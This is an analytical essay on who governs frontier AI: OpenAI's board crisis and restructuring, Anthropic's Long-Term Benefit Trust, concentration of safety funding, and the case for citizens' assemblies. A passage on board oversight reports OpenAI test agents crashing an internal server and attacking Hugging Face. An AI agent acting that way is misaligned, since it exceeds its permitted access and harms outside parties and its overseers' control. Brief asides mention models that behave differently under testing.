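On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because he had not been "consistently candid" with them. One of the four was Helen Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. A pending share sale valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, so many employees also stood to lose money if the company collapsed. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026,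 *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

Nobody disputed that the board had the legal power to dismiss Altman. But it had explained its decision poorly, and it could not run an AI company without researchers. Employees and investors reversed the decision, although they had no formal say in it.

There is little evidence that the board dismissed Altman to stop a reckless company, though the episode is often described that way. A law firm's 2024 review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If so, the board might not have heard of a risky release in time to stop it.

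### What the OpenAI Foundation can decide

According to Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the plan, OpenAI proposed in December 2024 to end the nonprofit's control of the company and leave it only the powers of a minority shareholder. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object because they supervise charities' assets. The final deal, in October 2025, created a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company that must also consider the public interest. The Fletcher School estimates that the deal left the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, with about one-fourth of the new corporation's stock.

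The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares and through contracts:

- It alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them, as Delaware News (2025) sets out.
- The company needs its written approval to change the mission, sell major assets or create new shares that vote on directors.
- Its Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a model's release.

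Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security issues. This is much stricter than the ordinary law for public benefit corporations, which lets directors weigh safety against profit as they see fit. But OpenAI hasn't published its definition of "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell how far the rule extends. For example, it doesn't explicitly cover lobbying, and a company could raise its profits a lot by lobbying against a safety law.

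A September 2026 audit by Not For Private Gain (2026) found that the Foundation formally had these powers but perhaps lacked the means to use them. The safety committee consisted of part-time board members with no known staff of their own. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, so the others were in effect supervising themselves. Two directors who joined both boards in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain is a coalition that opposed the restructuring, and it reads ambiguous evidence unfavourably, but OpenAI could settle several of its questions by publishing the contracts.

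Since that audit, the OpenAI Foundation has added Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment, to its board and safety committee. He attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer, so his appointment probably satisfies the 2025 deal's requirement for a second director who serves only the Foundation. It also gives the committee someone who can question OpenAI's technical claims, though it doesn't give the committee a staff.

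### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic was a public benefit corporation from the start. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that this form lets directors balance shareholders' interests with those of people the company affects and a stated public benefit. The law protects directors from investors who object to their caution, but does little to make them cautious. In Delaware, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the balance, so members of the public who bear the risk cannot.

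Anthropic therefore added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds a special share that pays nothing, but lets the trustees elect and remove four of the seven directors. Trustees choose their own successors and advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the Trust can also block some of these decisions, under rules that Anthropic had not disclosed by late October.

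The Trust has used its power to choose directors, including Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. When Narasimhan joined in 2026, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust were now a majority of the board. But by October one of the Trust's four seats was empty, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three others. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) points out that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie under the rules then in force.

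Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 under new rules. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share that gives its seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. That share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The Trust's share has no expiry date, so the Trust will probably gain power as founders leave.

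Until then, one clause may determine who controls the board. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) reports that one of the Trust's four directors has a "designated" seat. If the Trust fills that seat or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the question to a vote of employees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, a founder and Dario's sister, sits on that committee. In a serious dispute, the Trust and the founders can each count on three directors, and the employees could decide who gets the seventh. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

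That may be a sensible response to what happened at OpenAI, where employees overruled the board without any procedure. Anthropic's employees may also care more about safety than its investors do. But they own shares and built the models, so they are an odd choice to settle the dispute when the Trust wants to hold a model back.

Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Its four trustees in October were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the economist Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. They are well equipped to notice when managers are evasive, but they depend on Anthropic, or on the outside evaluators it admits, for the details of a model's behaviour. The Trust is also not fully separate from management. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds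 Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that a fifth trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become an Anthropic executive. Trustees who might want such a job have a reason to avoid conflict with the people who would offer it.

### Who pays for safety research

Donors can steer the field without sitting on a board, by choosing which research to fund. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated in late 2024 that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Most of that money passed through Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single call for proposals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Tallinn's money,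 gave about $34 million in its 2025 round, most of it for work on AI.

AI developers' wealth will soon be far larger than these sums. The OpenAI Foundation's stake is worth close to $200 billion. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year on health, the economic effects of AI, community support and "AI resilience". Not For Private Gain criticises this as slow, because American private foundations generally have to pay out 5% of their assets a year and $1 billion is about 0.5% of the Foundation's stake. Anthropic has put about 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which would be worth $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported before the share sale. Each of its founders has also pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the pledges would total roughly $120 billion on Lichtenberg's figures for their holdings.

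Only part of this money will go to safety, but even 1% would be several times what either of the older funders offered in those rounds. The field would then depend less on one couple and more on two companies. A fund that holds Anthropic shares loses money if Anthropic delays a profitable model, and researchers who hope for a grant from it may hesitate to publish evidence that the model is unsafe. Selling the shares early and letting independent people choose the grants would weaken both effects.

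### The curse among funders

Grantmakers can suffer from the unilateralist's curse too. Suppose a group seeks funding for a harmful project, such as publishing a tool that strips the safeguards from open models. If five funders judge it independently and are as error-prone as the five developers, at least one will want to pay for it 57.8% of the time, compared with 15.9% for a sole funder.

Most research proposals, however, can do nothing worse than waste the money, and for these it is much better to have many funders. A sole funder turns down a good project, one worth +1, 15.9% of the time, while five independent funders all turn it down about once in 10,000 times. A sole funder's mistakes also tend to cluster. If it wrongly decides that an approach to alignment is hopeless, it rejects every proposal that uses it, and young researchers learn to work on something else.

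Some funders have built this reasoning into their procedures. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks several assessors to judge each applicant and favours projects that excite one of them over projects that all of them find acceptable. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund gave more than a hundred people budgets to recommend grants from, and its staff screened the recommendations mainly for possible harm. This is a good division of labour because one enthusiast can get an unusual idea funded, but a harmful project goes ahead only if the staff also miss the danger. The fund collapsed within the year, along with the cryptocurrency exchange that paid for it, and left grantees without money they had been promised. In a field with one or two large donors, funding depends on how their businesses fare as well as on their opinions.

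Funders can also tell each other which proposals they have rejected and why. Some funders ask on their application forms for permission to share the application with other funders for this purpose. Suppose a project is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and one funder likes it but learns that four others judged it harmful. If all five judgements are independent, the probability that the project is good is below 1%, and the funder should decline.

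But suppose that only the first funder studied the proposal and the next three followed its lead. Then there is one judgement against and one in favour, and the probability is 50%. The fifth funder can't tell from a list of rejections which case applies. Sharing verdicts too early therefore leaves five funders with little more than one independent judgement, and an applicant whom one influential funder misjudged may be rejected by all the others without learning why. Funders can keep most of the benefit of sharing by writing down their own assessments before they see anyone else's. They should also say whether they rejected a project as dangerous or merely as a poor use of money, since only the first is a reason for others to hold back.

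### Donors, critics and democracy

Political theorists have a more basic objection, which applies even to donors who judge well. In *Just Giving* (2018), Rob Reich describes large-scale philanthropy as an exercise of power by people whom nobody elected or can remove. The public also subsidises it. An American in the top income tax bracket who deducts a gift of $100 gives up about $65, and the treasury loses the rest, whatever other taxpayers think of the cause.

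Emma Saunders-Hastings argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that gifts can put recipients under donors' control even when the recipients benefit, particularly if donors attach conditions. In *The Tyranny of Generosity* (2022), Ted Lechterman argues that citizens should settle matters of common concern as equals, so a donor who settles them, even wisely, deprives other citizens of an equal say.

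This objection is stronger against some kinds of philanthropic control than others. A grant to study how models deceive people takes no decision away from voters, who can ignore the results. A donor who gave OpenAI $30 million received a board seat in return, and with it some influence over risks to everybody. Anthropic's trustees have more of this influence, and no public body appoints them. Their defenders can reply that without the Trust, founders and shareholders would make these decisions, so voters have lost nothing. That is true as long as nobody treats the Trust as a reason not to legislate.

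Amodei says he wants legitimate democratic processes to govern AI. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) replies that such a process would start with whether to build it, and that Amodei had already decided this for everyone. The unilateralist's curse strengthens this criticism. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. Many people worried about AI thought that another frontier developer would make the race worse. A few founders and donors who disagreed were enough to create one, and they may have been right, but none of the pessimists could stop them.

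Concentrated funding may also discourage criticism of the funders' ideas. Cremer (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, describes the reception of a paper in which she and Luke Kemp criticised mainstream research on existential risk. Much of that research is connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers. Senior scholars told them privately that people who criticised central figures might lose their funding, and some tried to prevent publication. Cremer wanted the movement to break up its big funding bodies, protect whistleblowers and give people lower down more control over grants.

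Cremer said she did not know whether the fears were justified, and several funders replied that they were not. One wrote that the paper would not count against its authors in his decisions, another that whoever gave the warning "didn’t speak for Open Philanthropy", and two offered to fund critical work. A critic of the paper blamed much of its reception on what he or she saw as poor arguments. These replies are evidence against retaliation, but they don't solve the problem Cremer described. If most of a field's money comes from one place, people will censor themselves because of a rumour, and the funder may never learn what they would have said.

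Supporters of philanthropy have two good replies to the general critique. Small fields nearly always depend on a few specialists and donors, so the concentration in AI safety partly reflects other people's lack of interest. Foundations can also back ideas that a majority would refuse. In the 1950s Katharine McCormick paid for most of the research behind the contraceptive pill, when some American states still banned contraception. Reich himself defends foundations on similar grounds, because he thinks they can run long, risky experiments that governments and companies avoid, and leave it to the public to adopt those that work.

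The same freedom allowed the Carnegie Institution to fund the American eugenics movement's main research office for decades. Reich's defence works best for experiments that the public can later reject. It covers most research grants and some safety tools, but it doesn't cover a decision to train or release a model whose effects nobody could undo.

### Whether these bodies have stopped a risky step

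The clearest evidence that mission-bound bodies can intervene in AI development comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. His committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review. He said the company had not resisted. These were real interventions, but the public learned of them only because Musk sued, and it doesn't know which models they concerned, how long the delays lasted or whether they prevented any harm.

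The committee did not prevent the intrusion into Hugging Face. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to a test of its models on 27 June 2026 but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents then attacked Hugging Face. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier warnings. The committee's power to halt a release would have been of little use anyway, because the damage came from an unreleased model.

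Anthropic's Trust has chosen directors, but there is no public record of it removing one or blocking a training run or release. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, but it has not attributed that decision to the Trust. A trustee's private advice might have changed some decisions, and a company may never propose a step if it expects a refusal, but the public record contains only delays and no cancellations.

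Even a perfect board can stop only its own company's releases. If mission-bound boards at two of the five developers never approved a harmful release, at least one of the other three would still publish the model 40.4% of the time. OpenAI partly addresses this problem in its Charter, where it promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Keeping that promise would reduce the number of developers able to act, but OpenAI has said little about how it would keep it.

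## The case for democratic authority

Voters do not choose the trustees and directors who can hold back a model at Anthropic or OpenAI, although a bad decision could harm everyone. Supporters of democratic authority make two arguments for giving the public a say in such decisions. The argument from legitimacy is that people exposed to a risk should have a say in whether anyone takes it. The argument from accuracy is that many independent judges correct one another's mistakes. If experts judged every danger better than voters do, the argument from accuracy would fail, but voters would still have a claim to decide how much danger to accept.

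### Facts and acceptable risks

In an interview published in October 2026, Sam Altman said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Altman may be right about the trade, but knowing a lot about AI doesn't settle whether it is worth making.

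Suppose a training run has a 5% chance of ending in disaster and otherwise brings large benefits. Someone who thinks the disaster would be ten times as bad as the benefits are good should approve the run, because on that view any risk below about 9% is acceptable. Someone who thinks it would be fifty times as bad should refuse, because the limit is then about 2%. Better tests might correct the 5%, but they can't settle whether ten or fifty is the right number, since the two people already agree on every fact. The people who would suffer the disaster have at least as good a claim to choose that number as the head of a company.

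The argument from accuracy builds on Condorcet's jury theorem. A *citizens' assembly* is a body of people chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate and recommend or decide. If an assembly has 101 members, each is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 16% of the time. A large group amplifies whatever tendency its members have, so the quality of the briefing matters more than the number of members. Because everyone hears the same briefing, adding members cannot correct a mistake in it.

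The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues in *Democratic Reason* (2012) that ordinary people also bring diversity. She draws on models by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a random group of problem-solvers often beat a group of the best individuals, because the best ones used similar methods and got stuck in the same places. The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in 2014 that the theorem behind this result has very little bearing on real groups. For AI, diversity probably helps most in noticing consequences that engineers overlook, and it helps much less in working out whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

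### Whose catastrophe, and who causes it

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp apply the argument from legitimacy to the researchers who study human extinction. In *Democratising Risk* they criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs:

- Transhumanism, here the belief that technology could turn people into beings with far better lives.
- Total utilitarianism, the belief that people should maximise the total amount of well-being, including by bringing more happy people into existence.
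- Strong longtermism, the belief that effects on the very distant future should often decide what people do now.

On this approach, any permanent failure to reach humanity's technological potential is an existential catastrophe. A billion years of sustainable and equal life without major new technology would therefore count as one, as would extinction in a nuclear war.

Cremer and Kemp think few people would agree. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men and the median age was in the early thirties. Neither survey asked the general public, so this is thin evidence of what most people think. Cremer and Kemp accept that nobody knows how the public would answer, and that an unpopular view may still be true. But they argue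 that relying on a single unusual view is dangerous when nobody is certain which moral theory is right.

The danger is clearest in expected-value calculations. One low estimate is that 10^16 people could still live on Earth. By that estimate, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth ten billion lives, more than the number alive today. Someone who trusts this calculation could justify almost any emergency measure, including the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom described but did not outright recommend.

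In the 2024 revision of *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp call this "response risk", the risk that a measure against catastrophe does more harm than good. Emergency powers are a familiar case. After a fire at the German parliament in February 1933, the government suspended civil liberties by decree to counter a supposed communist uprising, and the decree stayed in force until 1945. Rotblat and others worked on the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. That fear proved mistaken but the weapons remained, which makes the project a closer parallel to AI than emergency powers are.

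Cremer and Kemp propose a democratic, risk-averse approach. Researchers would study how humanity might go extinct separately from why extinction would be bad, and would state their moral assumptions openly. They would also learn from fields such as disaster risk reduction, and submit their policy proposals to deliberation among a much wider range of people. A large expected gain would no longer be enough on its own to justify a small chance of disaster.

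Their criticism matters more for deciding how to respond to the danger from AI than for judging its size. The danger is no smaller for someone who cares only about people alive today, who still has good reason to stop a system that might kill them. But a permanent ban on superintelligence would be a catastrophe on the techno-utopian approach and quite acceptable on many others, so a board or agency whose members share that approach might reject an option that most of the public would choose.

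Kemp goes further in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of societal collapse over about 5,000 years. He calls a society a "Goliath" if some people in it dominate others to control energy and labour. He argues that inequality makes such societies fragile, and that small groups (nuclear-armed states, large fossil fuel companies and AI developers) now produce most of the threats to the whole world. His remedies include citizens' assemblies and limits on private wealth.

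This is a serious reply to the claim that fewer capable actors make everyone safer, because the few who remain may be the ones creating the danger. The evidence that giving more people a say would have prevented that danger is weaker. American, British and French voters have known about their countries' nuclear weapons for decades and have repeatedly elected governments that kept them.

### How far voters and experts disagree

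American voters worry more about AI than AI experts do. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered voters and 120 AI experts about 18 possible harms, ranging from biased decisions to the collapse of civilisation. Voters rated the harms as more likely and more damaging, and more of them wanted to slow AI down. Both groups thought the existential harms were less likely than the others but would be much worse if they happened. More than half of each group wanted international bodies to manage the risks. Only about 26% of voters and 15% of experts would leave the job to technology companies.

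The experts had all published at leading machine learning conferences, but only 120 of the 8,000 the researchers contacted took part, so they may not be typical. The results also do not show which group is right. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that experts may play down risks they are creating, or that voters may overreact to vivid topics such as terrorism.

Later polls show the same gap. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to benefit the United States over the next twenty years. Yet majorities of both groups worried that the government would regulate it too little. In a 2026 *Wall Street Journal* poll that Austin cites, 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation, and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place.

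The pause was more popular than regulation, which is odd because a pause would need some kind of regulation to enforce it. People angry about a data centre near their home may also have answered yes without having any view on frontier models. Frazier (2026) observes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only a broad indication of what the public wants.

Experts also disagree widely. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. On most wordings of the question, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad was 5%, but between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, put it at 10% or more. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun, has put the chance of extinction within thirty years at 10% to 20%, while LeCun dismisses the idea. *There is still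 time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance above 10% within a decade.

Experts who disagree this much can't simply decide on the public's behalf. Hinton's estimate of the risk is too high for someone who would accept 9%, and LeCun's is low enough for someone who would accept only 2%, so the choice of expert largely determines the decision. But an assembly would also face this problem, because its members would have to weigh the same conflicting estimates with less knowledge.

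### What people have decided about AI so far

Several organisations have tried to get better answers by giving people time and information. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026) describes exercises that AI companies ran or paid for. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes an assembly in Snohomish County, Washington.

| Exercise | Who took part | Subject | Result |
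|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's forum, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Harassment in virtual reality | Advice to Meta |
| Meta's forums, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each time, from several countries | Chatbots' openness with users, cultural differences, storage of data | Advice to Meta |
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a language model | A test model, less biased in some areas |
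| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | 10 teams, from nearly 1,000 applicants | Ways of collecting public views | Prototypes |
| Snohomish County's assembly | 40 residents chosen by lot, over three weekends | The county's own use of AI | 35 recommendations, out of more than 50 proposed |

Anthropic's exercise had the most traceable effect on a product. The company later added one of the resulting principles, on disability rights, to Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic trains its models to follow. But a small internal team, with help from the model and a few outside experts, wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. So far, public input has affected the companies' models only when the companies chose to use it.

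Participants in these exercises were not asked whether a company should train or release a frontier model, and they made no forecasts about such models that could be checked later. The exercises are good evidence that ordinary people can discuss AI and agree on recommendations, but no evidence that they can judge its most serious risks accurately.

Citizens' assemblies on other subjects show that a recommendation is more effective when it goes to a binding vote. In Ireland, 99 citizens considered the constitutional ban on abortion and recommended liberalising the law. Parliament put the question to a binding referendum in 2018, and 66% of voters agreed to remove the ban. In France, 150 citizens made 149 proposals on climate change. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but his government changed or dropped many of them, and the members gave its response an average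 mark of 3.3 out of 10. Both groups worked carefully, but the French proposals did not go to a binding vote.

Assemblies also suit some questions better than others. According to *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, they can decide which values AI should serve and how much risk is acceptable, and can review whether institutions acted legitimately. But they are badly suited to diagnosing an incident, which takes expertise, speed and sometimes access to dangerous information. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a council with a similarly limited task. Its 100 representative members would serve two-year terms and, after a three-month briefing, select constitutions for AI models. This would give the public power over how a model behaves, but not over whether a company builds it.

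### A global assembly on the pace of AI

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue that citizens should decide how fast developers may advance the technology. They propose a global citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Audrey Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador and was its first minister of digital affairs.

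The proposal responds to calls from within the AI industry for a slowdown. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for AI models to improve more slowly. Altman agreed within hours, and Elon Musk replied "Dario is right." More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had also asked the American government to back an international slowdown. But the companies could not simply agree to slow down, because each feared its rivals, and the American and Chinese governments feared each other.

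Landemore and Tang think that each side would prefer a shared slowdown if it could trust the others to keep to it, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt. Their solution is assurance rather than coercion, and assurance requires both verification and a witness whom every side believes. The outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI could supply some of the verification. But the companies invited them in and wrote the risk thresholds that the evaluators apply, so their word will not reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. The American and Chinese governments would not trust each other's agencies either, which is why the witness should be independent of both.

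Even if members chosen by lot were independent, they could not find a hidden training run themselves. They would depend on inspectors, who would need governments and companies to let them in. Members from authoritarian countries might also face pressure at home, so the assembly would have to protect them before other governments could trust their votes.

Tang wants only some AI to slow down. In a Japanese television interview, Tang compared AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets, according to SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026). In Tang's view, uses known to be safe, such as translation, should keep accelerating, with computing power redirected to them from unknown territory. Such a rule would be easier to defend than a general pause, but somebody would still have to decide which systems are safe enough to accelerate.

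A month before the essay with Tang, Landemore had proposed a related process that would produce a global constitution for AI. It has three stages, so that something exists even if time runs out:

1. AI companies use their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. This would produce a draft within months.
2. People from around the world discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems moderating, and correct it.
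3. Countries hold citizens' assemblies, ideally with referendums, and a global assembly ratifies, changes or replaces the text.

Landemore compares the constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have invoked for decades. She doesn't expect the constitution to bind states as a treaty would. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or favourable supplies of chips. That would be a real penalty, but the governments that control the chips would have to impose it, and the United States, which has the most influence over chip supplies, might itself refuse to take part.

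Some of what a global assembly would need already exists. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, describe a permanent assembly that was then being set up, though with climate change as its first subject. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign seeks to make citizens' deliberation part of international AI governance, and in July 2026 it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither the assembly nor the campaign has authority over AI developers.

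### Delay, secrets and manipulation

Irish voters changed their constitution about a year and a half after the assembly began to discuss abortion, and a frontier developer can release several models in that time. DemocracyNext, which promotes assemblies and counts more than 1,000 worldwide, concedes that they are slow, expensive and hard to scale. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* replies that panels can reconvene quickly and that several can work on different problems at once. The European Union has already held ten such panels, with about 2,000 randomly chosen citizens in total.

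A better reply is that voters don't have to decide each case. An assembly could fix in advance what officials may do in an emergency, as the Effective Altruism Forum post suggests, and officials could then act within hours. These limits would also reduce the danger that Cremer and Kemp describe in emergency powers. But an assembly can set limits only for emergencies that somebody has thought of.

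Secrecy is a smaller obstacle than it looks, because voters can judge most proposals about AI without the dangerous details. American courts already do something like this in criminal trials, where a 1980 law lets a judge show the jury a summary in place of a classified document. The summary has to be honest, and in a trial two opposing sides can check it. An assembly would need a similar check, such as review by a critic of the developer who has seen the full evidence.

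Even supporters of AI-assisted deliberation worry about manipulation. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which compared 25 AI models with a survey of values in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and in some cases were more secular or individualist than those of any society. If such models summarised everyone's answers in a deliberation, they could shift the result towards those values, and the companies that control them have an interest in the outcome. Landemore proposes using several models, recording where they disagree and letting people check their work. Weinberg (2026) is less hopeful about AI-assisted deliberation and argues that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern it.

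Choosing members by lot prevents a company from buying its way into an assembly, since nobody knows in advance who will serve. Once the names are known, however, a company has only 100 people to influence and two years to do it. Shorter terms would reduce the opportunity but also leave members more dependent on whoever briefs them.

An assembly's organisers can decide a great deal by setting the agenda. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* expresses doubt that AI safety would come up in most assemblies outside a few countries, and warns that an early verdict could stick. It compares this to a world assembly on climate in the early 1970s concluding that air pollution was urgent and climate change a problem for later. A fixed date for reconsidering the verdict would help, provided nobody had taken an irreversible step in the meantime.

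### Foreign voters and majorities that want more risk

National democracy leaves out most of the people at risk. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so if American voters alone decided what American developers may do, the other 96% would have no say. In a global assembly of 100 people, chosen in proportion to population, about four would be American, 17 Chinese and 18 Indian. Such an assembly follows directly from the argument from legitimacy, but it is hard to imagine an American government letting it make a decision about the country's leading industry.

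A global vote might also be less cautious than an American one. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. The Chinese respondents were more urban and better educated than the general population, and people who like AI products may not accept a risk of extinction. Still, majorities may not be as averse to risk as Cremer and Kemp would like. People in poor countries, or with diseases that AI might help to cure, could reasonably accept more danger than a comfortable American would.

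If 60% of voters approve a training run with a 5% chance of killing everyone, the other 40% bear that risk without having agreed to it, and supporters of democracy have to decide whether they would accept that. Many constitutions require more than a simple majority for changes that are hard to reverse, and the same could apply to AI. For example, a dangerous step might need the support of two-thirds of an assembly, while a simple majority could stop one already under way. Sah and Stiglitz's result also favours a higher threshold, since the number of approvals a group should require rises with the expected losses. Such a rule protects cautious minorities but sometimes blocks a beneficial system that most people want.

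### Rule by the knowledgeable or rule by all

Philosophers call rule by those who know most *epistocracy*. Jason Brennan defends it in *Against Democracy* (2016) by comparing elections to criminal trials. A defendant has a right not to be convicted by an ignorant or careless jury, and Brennan thinks citizens have a similar right not to live under an incompetent electorate's decisions. The best-known reply is David Estlund's earlier argument in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing the right answer doesn't entitle anyone to impose it. People can also reasonably reject any test for choosing the wise, because those who pass may share a bias that nobody has detected.

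Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, apply this dispute to the values that AI systems should follow. Nobody knows for certain which values are correct, and reasonable people disagree even about whether there are correct answers. Such knowledge would justify building those values into the systems. Without it, supporters of democracy want to justify the choice of values politically, by having everyone affected help make it.

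Steingrüber and Baum are sceptical of the argument from accuracy. Real voters seldom meet Condorcet's conditions. Even when they do, experts can also use the theorem by voting among themselves. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, so people who favour democracy because there may not be one cannot easily rely on it.

They find more promise in the idea that experts who choose an AI system's values may illegitimately coerce its users, but supporters would have to show that a system's values can coerce people, that this would be illegitimate, that a democratic choice would remove the illegitimacy and that expert rule could not. They suspect that neither pure democracy nor pure expert rule is enough, and suggest combining the two, with safeguards against anyone monopolising AI.

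The argument about coercion is stronger for dangerous training runs than for chatbots' values, because people can't opt out of a catastrophe, whereas a user who dislikes one chatbot's values can often switch to another. The argument from accuracy also fits training runs better, because whether a model will escape its developer's control is a question of fact, though nobody yet knows the answer.

Experts might estimate the danger while the public decides how much is acceptable. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a limit of this kind, deciding that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident. Appointed officials chose that number, but an assembly or a legislature could choose one for AI. However, engineers can estimate the risk from a reactor far better than anyone can estimate the risk from a frontier model. When credible estimates range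 from almost zero to 20%, the experts who pick the estimate still hold most of the power, whatever limit the public has set.

### When someone ignores the vote

Under most of these schemes, a developer could ignore the decision and suffer little more than embarrassment.

| Scheme | What happens to an actor that ignores the decision |
|---|---|
| A company's own public consultation | Nothing, unless the company has bound itself |
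| A citizens' assembly that advises a government | Nothing, unless the government turns the advice into law |
| A national law | Fines, closure or prison, but only within the country's reach |
| Landemore's global constitution | Damage to its reputation, and perhaps the loss of chips and shared research |
| Landemore and Tang's assembly | Rivals that learn of it can stop holding back |
| A treaty with trade penalties | The loss of goods that it needs from the members |

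The political scientist Henry Farrell argues in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* that the schemes AI companies sponsor bind a company only if it later chooses to be bound. He sees real democracy as a struggle over power and resources, which good institutions moderate but do not replace with calm discussion. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* therefore criticises research for concentrating on small bodies chosen by lot, and favours lasting democratic publics instead. The record of the company exercises fits this view, since an assembly that has disbanded can't punish those who ignore it the way voters, unions and campaign groups can punish a legislator.

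Laws can stop companies that ignore public opinion. The European Union's elected parliament and member governments adopted the AI Act in 2024. It lets the European Commission ask a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market, and fine the developer if it refuses. But the EU cannot prevent an American or Chinese company from training the model in its own country.

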